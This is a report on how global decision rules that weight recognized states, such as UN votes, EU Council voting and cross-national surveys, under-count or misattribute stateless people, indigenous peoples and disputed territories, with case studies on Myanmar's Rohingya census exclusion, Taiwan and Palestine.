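# Stateless people, indigenous peoples and unrecognized polities when global weight runs through states

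## How global weight runs through recognized states

State-based weighting is any rule that gives weight in a global decision to recognized states, or to people only through a state's count of them. The United Nations General Assembly uses such a rule, giving each member government one vote. The Council of the European Union does too, though it also takes account of each member state's population. Most surveys of world opinion also weight by state, drawing a separate sample in each country. In this report, a recognized state means a member of the United Nations unless the text says otherwise. *United Nations Membership* (2024), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the United States Congress, counts 193 members as of December 2024. The newest was South Sudan, which joined in 2011.

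Such rules are convenient because states run censuses and have governments that can send delegates, and nearly everyone lives in one. But dividing the world's people by state works less well for some groups. Stateless people, whom no state considers its nationals, may appear in no state's figures. Indigenous peoples, who have historical continuity with societies that existed before conquest, colonization or present borders, mostly live as minorities inside larger states. Some territories govern themselves while a neighbouring state claims them, and diasporas live under one government but belong to another country by citizenship or loyalty. How much weight each group loses depends on the rule. Deciding globally which values AI systems should follow raises the same question, because it also requires a rule for combining the world's views.

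### Votes, populations and samples

The unit of weight is the state, people or person to which a rule assigns weight. In the UN General Assembly the unit is the state, because Article 18 of the UN Charter gives each member one vote. The legal idea behind one state, one vote is older than the UN. Under Article 4 of the *Montevideo Convention on the Rights and Duties of States* (1933), a treaty among American governments, states are juridically equal, and their rights follow from their existence, not their power. A state's size does not affect its vote, but two states that merge have one vote instead of two. Egypt and Syria went from two memberships to one when they merged as the United Arab Republic in 1958, and back to two when Syria left in 1961, although the population stayed much the same.

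The second rule scales a state's weight to its population. The Council of the European Union, where ministers from the 27 member states vote on EU laws, combines it with the first. According to the Council's *Qualified majority*, a proposal normally passes if at least 55% of the member states (15 of 27) vote for it and those states hold at least 65% of the EU's population. Malta and Germany count equally in the first test, but in the second Germany has 18.47% and Malta 0.13%, on the 2026 figures in the Council's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (2025). But a blocking minority needs at least four states, so three large ones cannot stop a proposal, however many people they have.

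Each state supplies the population figure used to calculate its weight. According to EUR-Lex's *Demography statistics*, a summary of the relevant EU regulation, governments compile the data using their own national sources and practices. For voting in the Council, they must report their total usually resident population (European Commission, 2024). Residents who are not citizens therefore add to a government's weight, whether or not they can vote in its elections.

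Surveys also produce state weights, because they set sample sizes country by country. The World Values Survey, which has asked people about their values in more than 120 societies since 1981, set a target for each national team in its seventh wave, from 2017 to 2022. Each team needed an effective sample (the size after allowing for the sampling design) of 1,200 people, or 1,000 where the population was under 2 million, and at least 1,500 in very large and diverse countries. If an analyst pools the interviews without reweighting them, the result is close to one state, one vote. The World Values Survey (2023) file for China holds 3,036 interviews, about 2.5 times the 1,223 in the file for Armenia, although China's population is about 470 times as large.

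The usual correction is a population weight. The European Social Survey's *Weighting* gives the formula as the population aged 15 and over divided by the number of people interviewed, with a constant for scale. Without this weight, figures that combine countries over-represent the small ones. The World Values Survey publishes a similar weight, under which each Chinese respondent stands for about 458,827 people and each Armenian respondent for about 2,427. Multiplying these by the number of interviews in each country gives 1.393 billion and 2.97 million, the two national populations. An analyst can therefore move the same data from the first rule to the second after the fieldwork by switching on one variable.

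All three rules give each counted person a share:

share of a person = weight of the state ÷ number of people counted in it

A group's share of global weight is the sum of its counted members' shares across all states. Under population weighting, everyone counted has the same share, one divided by the total number of people counted. When states have equal votes, people in more populous states have smaller shares, so an Armenian's share of a General Assembly vote is about 470 times a Chinese citizen's.

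The formula leaves the share of a person whom no state counts undefined, because there is no state whose weight can be divided and no total that includes the person. If a number is required, it must be zero, because the shares of the people who are counted already add up to one. Those people therefore hold the weight that the uncounted person lacks.

### Who gets to be a unit

Lawyers deciding what counts as a state usually start with Article 1 of the Montevideo Convention, although only 16 states, all in the Americas, had ratified the treaty by 2016. Under Article 1, a state should have a permanent population, a defined territory, a government, and the capacity to enter into relations with other states. Under Article 3, a state's political existence does not depend on recognition by other states.

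Crawford (2019), in *Recognition of states and governments*, sets out an old dispute over what recognition does. On the declaratory theory, recognition acknowledges a state that already exists in law and fact. On the constitutive theory, recognition by other states creates the state as a legal person. Crawford thinks the constitutive theory is impossible to accept if one follows it to its conclusions. Its defenders must explain how many states have to recognize the newcomer, whether it could exist for one neighbour and not for another, and whether the neighbour that refused recognition could then annex it. State practice also counts against the theory. Arab governments that deny recognition to Israel have long held it accountable under humanitarian law, which would make little sense if it were not a state.

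The jurist Hersch Lauterpacht gave the best defence of the constitutive theory. He argued that whether a community has become a state is a hard question of fact and law that somebody has to answer. With no impartial international body to decide, existing states must, and they have a legal duty to do it honestly. Crawford replies that such a duty makes the constitutive theory effectively the same as the declaratory one. But he concedes that there is little value in asserting that Taiwan or Somaliland is a state if no one will deal with it as one.

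That concession matters more than the doctrine for the distribution of weight. A polity may meet all four Montevideo criteria and have a right not to be invaded, yet have no vote. The vote comes with membership of the United Nations, and existing member states decide who joins, so voting weight is constitutive even if statehood is declaratory.

Article 4 of the United Nations Charter opens membership to peace-loving states that accept the Charter's obligations and that the organization judges able and willing to carry them out. An applicant sends the Secretary-General a formal declaration accepting those obligations. The 15-member Security Council then considers whether the applicant meets the Charter's conditions, as its *Resolution 37 (1947)* requires, and votes on whether to recommend admission. A recommendation needs at least nine votes in favour, with no permanent member (China, France,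 Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States) voting against. If the General Assembly then approves the application by two-thirds of the members present and voting, membership begins the same day. The Assembly cannot admit an applicant without the Council's recommendation, but the United Nations' *Rules of procedure* allow it to send the application back for the Council to reconsider.

In 1948 the International Court of Justice advised that UN members may judge an applicant only on the Charter's conditions, not on political interests. Members have not kept to this. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Soviet Union blocked Kuwait's application in 1961 partly because of Kuwait's defence arrangements with Britain. In April 2024 the United States vetoed the Palestinian application. Some of the UN's founding members were not independent states. India and the Philippines joined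 before independence, and Byelorussia and Ukraine had their own seats while they were Soviet republics.

Crawford treats admission to the United Nations only as evidence of statehood, not as a collective act of recognition that settles who is a state. He points out that Article 4 of the UN Charter makes statehood a condition of membership, and that the two Koreas joined some 43 years after declaring independence. The UN says it has no power of recognition, which it leaves to states and governments. Survey organizers can choose more freely whom to include. The World Values Survey's seventh wave covers Hong Kong, Macau, Puerto Rico and Taiwan, none of which is a UN member.

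### Four kinds of loss

The rest of this report uses omission, misattribution, dilution and division as working labels, but international law has no such list.

A person or group loses weight by omission when no count includes them. This appears to happen to the people of northern Cyprus, which the internationally recognized Cypriot government does not control. The EU's voting figures for 2026 give Cyprus a population of 982,966. *Cyprus population rises to 983,000 in 2024, ageing trend continues*, a report by the news agency CNA, gives 983,000 for the government-controlled areas alone. The description of the 2021 census held by the UN Statistics Division also refers to a mapping of the government-controlled area. The two population figures match very closely, which suggests but does not confirm that the EU weight leaves out the north.

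Misattribution deprives people of a voice because it counts them under a government that does not govern them or that they did not authorize. Somaliland has governed itself since 1991, but Somalia's delegation speaks for Somaliland's territory at the United Nations.

The other two losses, dilution and division, affect people who are counted and whose government does govern them. A group can suffer both at once. Dilution happens when the rest of a state's population outvotes a group, as in Australia, where Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander peoples are a few percent of the population. Division happens when borders split a group among several states and leave it a minority in each, as with the Kurds in Turkey, Iraq, Iran and Syria.

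### Three states and a territory

An invented world with three recognized states shows how the losses differ. State A counts 100 million people, state B 10 million and state C 1 million, for a total of 111 million. Another 1 million stateless people live in B, which does not count them. Territory D, with 5 million people, governs itself, but A claims it. If A includes D in its figure, the recognized total rises to 116 million. The actual population is 117 million either way. An indigenous people of 2 million is already in the count, with 1.5 million members in A and 0.5 million in B.

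| | Equal states | Recognized populations (111 million) | The same, with D added to A (116 million) | All persons (117 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.33% | 90.09% | 90.52%, including D | 85.47% |
| B | 33.33% | 9.01% | 8.62% | 8.55% |
| C | 33.33% | 0.90% | 0.86% | 0.85% |
| Stateless people in B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.85% |
| Territory D | 0 | 0 | 4.31%, inside A | 4.27% |
| Indigenous people, inside A and B | 2.17% | 1.80% | 1.72% | 1.71% |

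The one million stateless people have no weight in any column but the last, where they have as much as C, a state of the same size that holds a third of all the weight under equal votes. If B began to count them as residents, as EU governments do for voting in the Council, its weight by population would rise from 9.01% to 9.82% (11 million of 112 million). The stateless people would no longer be omitted, but their weight would be misattributed to B, whose government would cast the extra votes.

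D's people have their largest share, 4.31%, in the column where A's government holds it for them. This is slightly more than they have when every person counts separately. Including D also raises A's own total at the expense of B and C. Under equal votes, A gains nothing from claiming D, since it has one vote either way. D's people would then have a nominal share of 1.59% (5 of 105 million, times a third), again held by A's government.

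The indigenous people have their largest share of global weight, on paper, when every state has an equal vote. Only a quarter of them live in B, but more than three-quarters of their 2.17% share comes from there because B's vote is divided among few inhabitants. This share overstates their influence. They are 1.5% of A's counted population and 5% of B's, so if each government follows its majority, they decide neither vote. C has half as many people as they do, but has a whole vote of its own. Weighting votes by population or counting every person does not fix this, because the indigenous people were already counted.

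A survey that followed the World Values Survey's plan would interview 1,500 people in A (if A counts as a very large country), 1,200 in B and 1,000 in C. If the answers were pooled without weights, A would supply 40.5% of them, B 32.4% and C 27.0%. About 82 of the 3,700 respondents would belong to the indigenous people, provided they could answer in the language of the questionnaire. National teams had to translate it only into languages that at least 15% of a country's population speaks, and this people's language would fall below that threshold in both states. Stateless residents have a better chance of being included here than under either voting rule, because the survey's target population includes adults in private households regardless of citizenship. Whether an interviewer reaches them depends on the list from which the national team draws its sample.

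### Being counted and having someone to speak for you

A share measures how much weight stands behind a person, but not who uses that weight. Crawford explains that in international law the state is the legal entity and the government represents it. A body counts as the government if it has secure de facto control of all or most of the territory. The leading case is the Tinoco arbitration, in which Britain pressed claims based on concessions from a former revolutionary government of Costa Rica that Britain had never recognized. The arbitrator, William Howard Taft, held that non-recognition could not outweigh the evidence that the regime had been in charge. The test does not require the population's consent. Governments sometimes make recognition conditional on democracy or the treatment of minorities, but these conditions concern relations they are free to refuse anyway.

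The United Nations gives a state a seat by admitting it as a member. It decides who sits in that seat through a separate check of credentials, the papers that delegates present at the start of each General Assembly session. From 1950 two governments claimed China's seat, one in Beijing and one on Taiwan. In 1971 the Assembly gave the seat to Beijing's representatives and expelled those of the government on Taiwan. China kept its membership and its one vote, but a different government now cast that vote.

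A group can also have a representative without having any weight. The Holy See, as an observer, has a delegation at the General Assembly but no vote. Territory D could hold fair elections and send an envoy with a better mandate than many ambassadors have, but the envoy would still carry no weight. A more accurate census would therefore do little for D or the indigenous people, because they lack a representative of their own whose vote counts. The stateless million in B also lack one, and they are not yet included in the figures.

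## Stateless people and why they are missing from the figures

The million stateless people in the invented state B have a real counterpart in Bangladesh, which hosts about 1.2 million stateless Rohingya, a Muslim minority from western Myanmar. *Global Trends*, the yearly statistical report of the UN refugee agency (UNHCR), gives a worldwide total of 4.5 million stateless people at the end of 2025, though UNHCR thinks the true number is likely to be much higher. The reported total is one and a half times the population of Armenia, which has a vote in the UN General Assembly.

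Article 1 of the 1954 Convention relating to the Status of Stateless Persons defines a stateless person as someone whom no state considers its national "under the operation of its law". The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, took the view in 2006 that this definition had become customary law, which would bind even states that never joined the treaty. EGRISS, a UN expert group on refugee, displacement and statelessness statistics, explains how to apply the definition in its *International Recommendations on Statelessness Statistics (IROSS)* (2023). The test covers only states with which the person has a link through birth, descent, marriage, adoption or habitual residence. "Law" includes decrees, regulations, court rulings and sometimes customary practice, and how officials apply it matters as well as its text. A woman who is a citizen under the wording of a statute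 may still be stateless if the authorities refuse to treat her as one.

The test also depends on what counts as a state, which is disputed for unrecognized polities. EGRISS starts from the Montevideo criteria and adds other factors, including self-determination, the prohibition on the use of force and the consent of the state that previously controlled the territory. Under this approach, someone whose only passport comes from an unrecognized polity may or may not be stateless. The UN guidance for census offices is simpler. They should record such a person as a citizen of the country that issued the proof of citizenship, even if their own government does not recognize that country.

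Refugees are outside their country because they fear persecution there, and most still have a nationality. Most stateless people have never left the country where they or their ancestors were born. Undocumented people lack papers, which makes their nationality hard to prove, but a state may well regard them as its nationals. Some recognized stateless people do have identity documents. UNHCR uses "undetermined nationality" as a temporary label for people who have no proof of any nationality and who either have links to more than one state or live under authorities who treat them as belonging elsewhere. A closer review may find that they are nationals of some state or of none. UNHCR includes them in its figure of 4.5 million.

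### How people end up without a nationality

States write their own nationality laws, within limits set by treaties and customary law. Most known stateless populations belong to racial, ethnic or religious minorities, in large part because these laws discriminate against them. Myanmar's 1982 citizenship law gives citizenship by birth to ethnic groups that had settled in the country before 1823, and the government does not count the Rohingya among them.

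Other people lose their nationality when their state disappears. After Yugoslavia broke up, its former citizens needed the nationality of one of the new states. In such cases, some people cannot get a new nationality because the law is restrictive, and others because they cannot prove their link to the new country. North Macedonia resolved its last known cases of statelessness from the break-up in 2025, more than thirty years later, and UNHCR reports that it was the first country in the Balkans to do so.

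Children can also be born stateless if their country of birth grants nationality only by descent and their parents' country does not extend it to children born abroad. When EGRISS wrote, women in 24 countries could not pass on their nationality on the same terms as men, so a child there might have no nationality if the father was stateless, unknown, dead or unwilling to take the necessary steps. The Dominican Republic has a special law that offers naturalization to people born there before 2007 to foreign parents without residence permits. Under this law, 450 people obtained birth certificates in 2025.

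### What the 4.5 million includes

Rohingya make up 41% of the stateless people in UNHCR's total, or about 1.8 million people. Around seven in ten of all reported stateless people live in four countries: Bangladesh (1.2 million), Côte d'Ivoire (931,000), Thailand (about 611,000) and Myanmar (519,600). This ranking partly reflects which countries count their stateless people. UNHCR had data from 100 countries for the end of 2025, one fewer than a year earlier, and some countries with a known stateless population report nothing. The United Nations' *Expert Group on Refugee, Internally Displaced Persons and Statelessness Statistics* (2022) says the figure current at the time, 4.3 million, "grossly underestimates" the real number.

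Changes from year to year are just as hard to interpret. The total rose by 3% in 2025, but UNHCR attributes the increases in Bangladesh and Malaysia mainly to better registration, including the registration of people who had arrived in earlier years. Thailand's figure has barely changed because new registrations have roughly offset grants of nationality (19,200 in 2025).

About 6 million Palestine refugees come under the mandate of UNRWA, a separate UN agency. UNHCR leaves them out of the population it protects or assists, so they are also missing from its count of stateless people. Not all 6 million would meet the definition of statelessness. Many in Jordan hold Jordanian nationality, and for others the answer depends on whether Palestine is a state and whom it considers its nationals. The 6 million figure is also uncertain. When UNRWA switched from counting the Palestine refugees registered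 in Lebanon to counting those living there, its figure for the country fell from 486,300 to 228,300.

The Institute on Statelessness and Inclusion, a non-governmental organization, has estimated that more than 15 million people are stateless worldwide. It started with UNHCR's earlier estimate of at least 10 million, which made some allowance for countries without data, and added stateless refugees and Palestinians, whom that estimate left out. The resulting total depends heavily on guesses about the countries that report nothing. But counting only the countries that report assumes there are no stateless people in the others, which is almost certainly a worse guess.

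### How a census misses stateless people

A census starts with maps and a list of dwellings. If stateless people live in an informal settlement that the mapping teams overlooked, no enumerator will visit them. Residence rules usually require that a person has lived in the country for most of the past year or intends to stay for at least six months, so nomads and newly arrived asylum seekers may not qualify. Enumerators can also skip stateless households if nobody has told them that the census includes noncitizens.

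Other stateless people are covered by the questionnaire but not recorded as stateless. If the list of possible citizenships contains only countries, an enumerator cannot record that someone has none. One adult normally answers for the whole household, and in a prison or hostel the administrator may answer for everyone, so the person replying may not know each person's citizenship status. People may not understand the word "stateless", or may not realize that it applies to them. Asking for the country of birth does not identify them either, because most stateless people were born in the country where they live.

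Some stateless people avoid the enumerator out of fear and are missing from the population total. Others answer the door but claim to be citizens, because they are afraid of the authorities or want to fit in with their neighbours, so they are included in the total but wrongly counted as citizens.

Finally, a government may decide to leave a group out. Sample surveys cannot make up for this, since EGRISS considers them unsuitable for estimating the size of a small population about which little is known.

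### Myanmar's census of 2014

Myanmar held a census in 2014, its first in more than thirty years. The Department of Population described the preparations in *Population and Housing Census of Myanmar, 2014* (2014). From June 2012, township immigration officers divided almost the whole country into an estimated 81,750 enumeration areas. They drew every structure on sketch maps and noted how many males and females lived in each household. Enumerators collected the data between 29 March and 10 April 2014. The United Nations Population Fund (UNFPA) gave technical support, and eight foreign governments contributed money.

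Myanmar's government had promised the sponsors of its census that Rohingya could identify themselves as such. It withdrew the promise the day before the count began, according to IOL's news report *Myanmar excludes Rohingyas from census*. In the north of Rakhine, the western state where most Rohingya lived, enumerators left out people who wanted to give their ethnicity as Rohingya. The Department of Population called this a security measure to avoid violence between communities. UNFPA stated in *Census Results Highlight Myanmar’s Development Needs* (2015) that the authorities had refused self-identification against its advice.

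Officials knew from the mapping where these households were and roughly how many people lived in them, but still left them out because of their answer to one question. That question was about ethnicity, which is legally separate from citizenship.

The Department of Population used the maps to estimate how many people it had missed. About 31% of the people on the Rakhine maps were absent from the count. Nationally, enumerators had found about 4% more people than the mapping teams had, so the department added 4% to the mapped population of the affected areas to get 1,090,000, about a third of Rakhine's published population of 3.19 million. This estimate assumes that the mapping was as complete in Rohingya villages as elsewhere, but people who fear the authorities have reason to understate the size of their households to an immigration officer. The estimate covers everyone the enumerators missed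 in the state, whatever their ethnicity, but it is very close to the 1.1 million Rohingya, most of them stateless, reported in SBS's *Myanmar publishes census, but Rohingya minority not recognised*.

The census also missed about 116,000 people in Kachin and Kayin states, for a different reason than in Rakhine, where the government obstructed the count. In Kachin, an armed group that controlled 97 villages would not let the enumerators in. In Kayin, another armed group did its own count and gave the census office the number of households and the population by sex.

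### In the total but not in the tables

Myanmar's published population includes an estimate of the people the census missed. *Union Figures at a Glance* (2015), a summary of the final results, gives a total of 51,486,253, but its urban and rural populations add up to 50,279,900. The difference of 1,206,353 is the official estimate of the people not counted in the three states. The tables include them in the total and the breakdown by sex, but not in the urban and rural figures. The department's earlier provisional report did much the same, using only the enumerated population after its opening tables.

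A census can miss stateless people entirely, or it can count them without recording that they are stateless. The Rohingya of Rakhine were included in the national total, but no table showed them as Rohingya or as stateless. This is probably common. The UN's population totals rest largely on national censuses and do not separate residents by citizenship, so they may include many stateless people without identifying them. Even statistics that separate citizens from others can list stateless people as "foreign citizens", as UN migration statistics do. EGRISS points out that this may mislead, since most stateless people were born in the country where they live and are not citizens of any other.

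When countries are weighted by population, people left out of the headcount add no weight, while people who are counted but not recorded as a separate group add weight that their government holds. Myanmar raised its population weight by about 2.2% when it added the 1.09 million to its total, and that weight went to the same government that would not let the Rohingya use their name. Leaving them out would have lowered Myanmar's weight without giving the Rohingya any.

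The effect on surveys is worse, because other people's answers fill the gap. Suppose a polling company samples only households that the census reached, then weights the answers to match each state's published population. Enumerators in Rakhine counted only 2.10 million people, about two-thirds of the published population, so each person the company can reach there would stand for about 1.5 people. The survey would therefore assign the missing third the views of their neighbours. SBS reported that fighting with Rakhine's Buddhist majority drove almost 140,000 people from their homes in 2012, so those neighbours are a poor guide to what the Rohingya think.

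Many of the people in that estimate have since left. Large-scale violence broke out in Rakhine in August 2017, and UNHCR estimates that 84% of stateless Rohingya were displaced at the end of 2025. EGRISS recommends that countries count refugees as residents if they are likely to stay for six months or more. If Bangladesh follows this rule, the weight of the Rohingya there moves from Myanmar to Bangladesh. Neither government considers them its nationals, and Myanmar's seat at the UN is contested. If Myanmar also keeps them in figures projected forward from 2014, both governments get weight for the same people.

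### Counting stateless people better

EGRISS wrote its recommendations because no full international standard for these statistics existed, and the UN Statistical Commission endorsed them in 2023. They sort people by how certain it is that they have no nationality:

| Category | Who belongs in it |
|---|---|
| A | Everyone in B and C, for countries that cannot tell the two apart |
| B | People whom the authorities where they live have formally recognized as stateless |
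| C, with links to another country | People without proof or recognition of a nationality who have ties abroad, or whom officials believe to have them, such as some border communities and long-settled migrants |
| C, without such links | People in the same position with no ties abroad, such as abandoned children whose parents are unknown |

The last row is needed because UNHCR's label of undetermined nationality applies only to people with a real or supposed link to another state. Without that row, an abandoned child whom nobody has formally recognized as stateless might not fit any heading. Category C also matters because B depends so much on governments. People cannot enter B by declaring themselves stateless, and when EGRISS wrote, fewer than 30 countries had a formal procedure for deciding who is stateless. A government that recognizes nobody can truthfully report zero for B, so a world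 total based on B alone could count the fewest people where governments are least willing to admit the problem.

EGRISS recommends that censuses include separate questions on citizenship and country of birth, with answer options for people who have no citizenship and people whose citizenship is unknown. It also recommends that census offices identify areas where stateless people live while drawing the census maps, translate the questionnaire, and test the questions on stateless people first. Interviews have gone better when someone the community trusts accompanies the interviewer. If people have fled their homes, enumerators can count them at clinics or food distribution points. EGRISS warns that even one extra census question is expensive. It suggests using surveys to learn how stateless people live once their approximate number and location are known, with extra interviews among them so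 that the results are reliable.

The global figures show little sign so far that countries have taken up the recommendations. The number of countries with data fell slightly between 2024 and 2025, and only 29 of them provided figures broken down by both age and sex, although those 29 account for 74% of the reported total. UNHCR still reported people of undetermined nationality under its older definition, and did not publish a paper on bringing its statistics into line with the recommendations until May 2026. This evidence is indirect, because a country may have improved its questionnaire but not yet held another census.

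Better methods would help most where the obstacle is a bad map or a badly worded question. They would probably not have changed the result in Rakhine, because Myanmar's 2013 census law already required the count to follow international guidelines and UNFPA was available to explain them.

### The risks of being counted

Some people have good reasons to stay out of a census. EGRISS warns that a leak of personal data could endanger stateless people and their families and ruin later attempts to count them. Even without names, a table that gives ethnicity or religion for a small district can point to a handful of households. Local interviewers may win trust more easily, but they can add to the risk because they know the people they interview. EGRISS asks for particular care over confidentiality when census offices hire them.

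The UN's principles for official statistics require statistical offices to keep individual answers confidential and use them only for statistics. Myanmar's census law also had a confidentiality clause. But the Ministry of Immigration and Population ran the census, and its township officers had drawn the maps that showed how many people lived in each household. It was a lot to ask Rohingya families, after decades of persecution, to trust that immigration officials would use what they learned only for statistics.

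The risk depends on what the count is for. An estimate of a group's size, like the 1.09 million for Rakhine, is enough to give the group weight and contains no names. Letting members vote or choose a representative requires some way to establish who they are, and a list of names is far more dangerous than an estimate if someone hostile obtains it. Bangladesh already has such records because it enrols Rohingya refugees biometrically before they can receive aid in the camps.

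## Disputed territories in population counts

Stateless people are missing from population figures because censuses do not reach them or do not record that they are stateless. People in disputed territories are usually easier to count. Taiwan keeps a population register, and Kosovo holds censuses. But governments disagree about which country's total should include these people, so any organization that publishes figures by country has to decide whether to list the territory separately, add its population to that of a state that claims it, or leave it out.

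How a population count lists a disputed territory affects the weight its people receive. If the territory has its own line, anyone who later assigns weight by line can give its people their own share. If the count adds them to a state that claims the territory but does not govern them, their weight is misattributed to that state. If it leaves them out, they receive no weight. Sometimes two governments report the same people, who then count twice.

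### Four lists behind most datasets

The UN Population Division estimates populations for 237 countries and areas in its *World Population Prospects*. About a quarter of the indicators for the UN's Sustainable Development Goals rely on these estimates, according to IISD's *Global population to peak this century*. The UN Statistics Division maintains the M49 standard, a list of places with three-digit codes for use in UN databases. The International Organization for Standardization publishes ISO 3166, which supplies letter codes such as FR and FRA for France. The World Bank publishes populations for more than 200 "economies", a term it uses without implying independence. M49 and ISO 3166 contain no populations, but a researcher who builds a dataset from either one adopts its list of places.

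| Territory | *World Population Prospects* | M49 | ISO 3166 | World Bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Own line, as a province of China | No line, part of China | Own code, as a province of China | Own economy |
| Palestine | Own line | Own line | Own code | Own economy, as West Bank and Gaza |
| Kosovo | Own line | No line, part of Serbia | No official code | Own economy |
| Western Sahara | Own line | Own line | Own code | No line; GDP inside Morocco's, population outside it |
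| Crimea | Inside Ukraine | No line | Inside Ukraine | Population inside Ukraine, GDP inside Russia |
| Somaliland | Inside Somalia | No line | No country code | Inside Somalia |
| Northern Cyprus | Inside Cyprus | No line | No country code | Population inside Cyprus, GDP left out |

The UN lists Taiwan and Kosovo separately in one statistical publication but not in another. The UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024, Data Sources* (2024) has an entry for each, and Kosovo's refers to the Security Council resolution that put it under international administration in 1999. The UN Statistics Division's *Standard Country or Area Codes for Statistical Use* has no line for either. According to notes reproduced in StatisticsTimes' *Countries by continents* (2019), the Statistics Division treats Taiwan as part of China and Kosovo as part of Serbia, but allows separate codes for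 them "for strictly statistical purposes".

Mismatches between population tables and lists of states can leave people out of a count. The UN Population Division's figure for China excludes Taiwan, which has its own line. An analyst who looks up only the 193 UN members would therefore find about 1.416 billion people for China and omit Taiwan's 23.1 million, even though the UN's position is that Taiwan belongs to China. Gapminder, a Swedish foundation that charts world statistics, runs a similar risk because in its *Geography*, "countries" usually means the UN's members and its two observer states, with Taiwan added only sometimes.

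Suzuki, Serajuddin and Mahler (2024), in *Population Estimates and Projections for the World Bank*, list the cases in which the Bank counts a territory in a country's GDP but not its population, or the reverse. Morocco's GDP includes Western Sahara, but its population does not. To calculate Morocco's income per head, the Bank adds Western Sahara's people (about 600,000, on UN estimates) to the population, but it does not publish the adjusted figure. For Cyprus, the Bank's population figure covers the whole island, while its GDP figure covers only the area the government controls. Suzuki and colleagues also state that the population figure from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, covers only that area, which makes it more likely that the EU's voting weight for Cyprus leaves out the north. The UN's estimate for the whole island, about 1.37 million, is roughly 40% higher than the EU's figure.

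Population totals can count the people of Crimea, which Russia seized in 2014, twice or not at all. Ukraine told the UN in July 2014 that it could no longer supply data for the peninsula, while Russian figures may include it, according to the UN Statistics Division's *Country and area nomenclature*. The UN Population Division counts Crimea as part of Ukraine. An analyst who uses Russian government figures for Russia and UN figures for Ukraine therefore counts about 2.5 million people twice. Using UN figures for Russia and Ukrainian government figures for Ukraine could leave them out.

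Agreement among these lists is weaker evidence than it looks, because they are partly drawn from one another. About two-thirds of the World Bank's population figures come from the UN Population Division. ISO explains in *The International Standard for country codes and codes for their subdivisions* that it takes its country names from UN sources, and Statistics Canada bases its list on ISO 3166 and M49.

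### Resolution 2758 and what it settled

Taiwan's treatment in population counts goes back to General Assembly resolution 2758 of October 1971. The resolution, which does not contain the word "Taiwan", recognized the representatives of the People's Republic, the government in Beijing, as "the only legitimate representatives of China to the United Nations" and expelled those of Chiang Kai-shek, the leader on Taiwan.

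Beijing holds that the resolution settled Taiwan's status even though it does not mention Taiwan. It argues that Taiwan is part of China and that the People's Republic has been China's only lawful government since 1949, so whoever represents China also represents Taiwan. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the Assembly could not describe the expelled delegates as representatives of the Republic of China because Chiang's government had no right to go on representing China, and "Taiwan authorities" would have been just as improper. The ministry adds that official UN documents have called the island "Taiwan, Province of China" ever since.

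Taiwan's government holds that UN General Assembly Resolution 2758 decided only who occupies China's seat at the UN. In its view, the resolution did not settle sovereignty over Taiwan or authorize the People's Republic of China, which has never governed the island, to represent its people. The United States also holds that the resolution left Taiwan's status open, and it takes no position on sovereignty over the island.

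Taipei and Washington have the better case on the wording, because a decision about who represents China does not define China's territory. The history is less clear, because in 1971 Beijing and Taipei each claimed to be the government of all China, including Taiwan, so neither was asking for the island to count as a separate country. The United States had proposed seats for both, but the Assembly adopted resolution 2758 first and never voted on that proposal.

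UN practice since then favours Beijing. UN-Habitat's *Guidelines standards* (2022), a guide to country names for staff of the UN agency for cities, quotes the passage about representatives, then states that since the resolution the UN has considered Taiwan a province of China "with no separate status". The same inference appears in the M49 notes. It depends on a premise about territory that the resolution does not contain. But a statistician at the UN has to follow the Secretariat's practice, whichever legal reading is better. The same practice has kept Taiwan out of the World Health Assembly since 2017.

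### Taiwan's weight under each treatment

The 2024 edition of *World Population Prospects*, still the UN Population Division's latest in October 2026, projects 2025 populations of 23.1 million for Taiwan and 1,416.1 million for China, excluding Hong Kong and Macau. Its world total for 2025 is 8,232 million, the figure quoted in *List of countries and dependencies by population*. If each state has one vote, there are 193 votes based on current UN membership, or 194 if Taiwan is counted separately.

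| | Taiwan separate | Merged with China | Taiwan omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes: Taiwan's people | 0.515% | 0.008%, held by Beijing | 0 |
| Equal votes: China | 0.515% | 0.518%, including Taiwan | 0.518% |
| By population: Taiwan's people | 0.28% | 0.28%, held by Beijing | 0 |
| By population: China | 17.20% | 17.48%, including Taiwan | 17.25% |

If each state has one equal vote, counting Taiwan separately gives its people about 62 times the voting share they have when counted as part of China. With their own seat, they would have 1/194 of the total vote. As part of China, they are 1.6% of the people represented by one vote, so their share is 1/193 × 23.1/1,439.2, or 0.0083%. That share is only nominal, because they have no part in choosing the delegates who cast China's vote.

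Population weighting reverses the pattern. Taiwan's 23 million people carry 0.28% of the total weight whether they are counted separately or merged with the mainland's population, so the dispute is over who controls that weight. Merging them gives Beijing an additional 0.28 percentage points. If Beijing let everyone in the merged population vote, misattribution would end but dilution would not, because mainland voters would outnumber those on Taiwan by about 61 to 1. Omitting Taiwan's people is the only treatment that benefits every other country, but it increases each country's share by only about 0.3% in relative terms.

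### Counting Palestinians

Palestine has a line in all four lists. The General Assembly made it a non-member observer state in 2012, which gives it a place at the UN but no vote. UN-Habitat tells its staff to write "State of Palestine" in official documents, but allows "Occupied Palestinian Territory, including East Jerusalem" for the area Israel has occupied since 1967. Deciding whom to count in Palestine's population is harder than listing it.

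The Palestinian Authority's Central Bureau of Statistics held censuses in 1997, 2007 and 2017. The 2017 census put the population at 4.78 million, including 1.9 million in Gaza. Israel has annexed East Jerusalem, which most states do not recognize, and restricts the bureau's work there, so the bureau has relied on estimates for the annexed area. Israel's own statistical office counts Palestinians there as residents of Israel, although most are not Israeli citizens. Adding the two offices' totals therefore counts well over 300,000 people twice.

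Israel's statistics office counts the roughly half a million Israelis who live in West Bank settlements outside East Jerusalem, but not the Palestinians in the towns around them. The Palestinian statistics bureau does the reverse. This division by nationality matches people to the authorities they might regard as their own better than a rule of residence would. If the Palestinian total included everyone living in the West Bank, as the EU's rule of usual residence would suggest, settlers who vote in Israeli elections would add about a tenth to Palestine's weight.

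Gaza has had no census since the war began in October 2023. Demographers normally carry a population forward from the last census by adding births, subtracting deaths and adjusting for migration. War makes each step harder because hospitals that would register births and deaths have closed, bodies lie under rubble, and families who left may not return. At the end of 2024 the Palestinian Central Bureau of Statistics estimated that Gaza's population had fallen by about 6%, to about 2.1 million. It attributed the decline to about 100,000 departures and more than 55,000 people dead or presumed dead.

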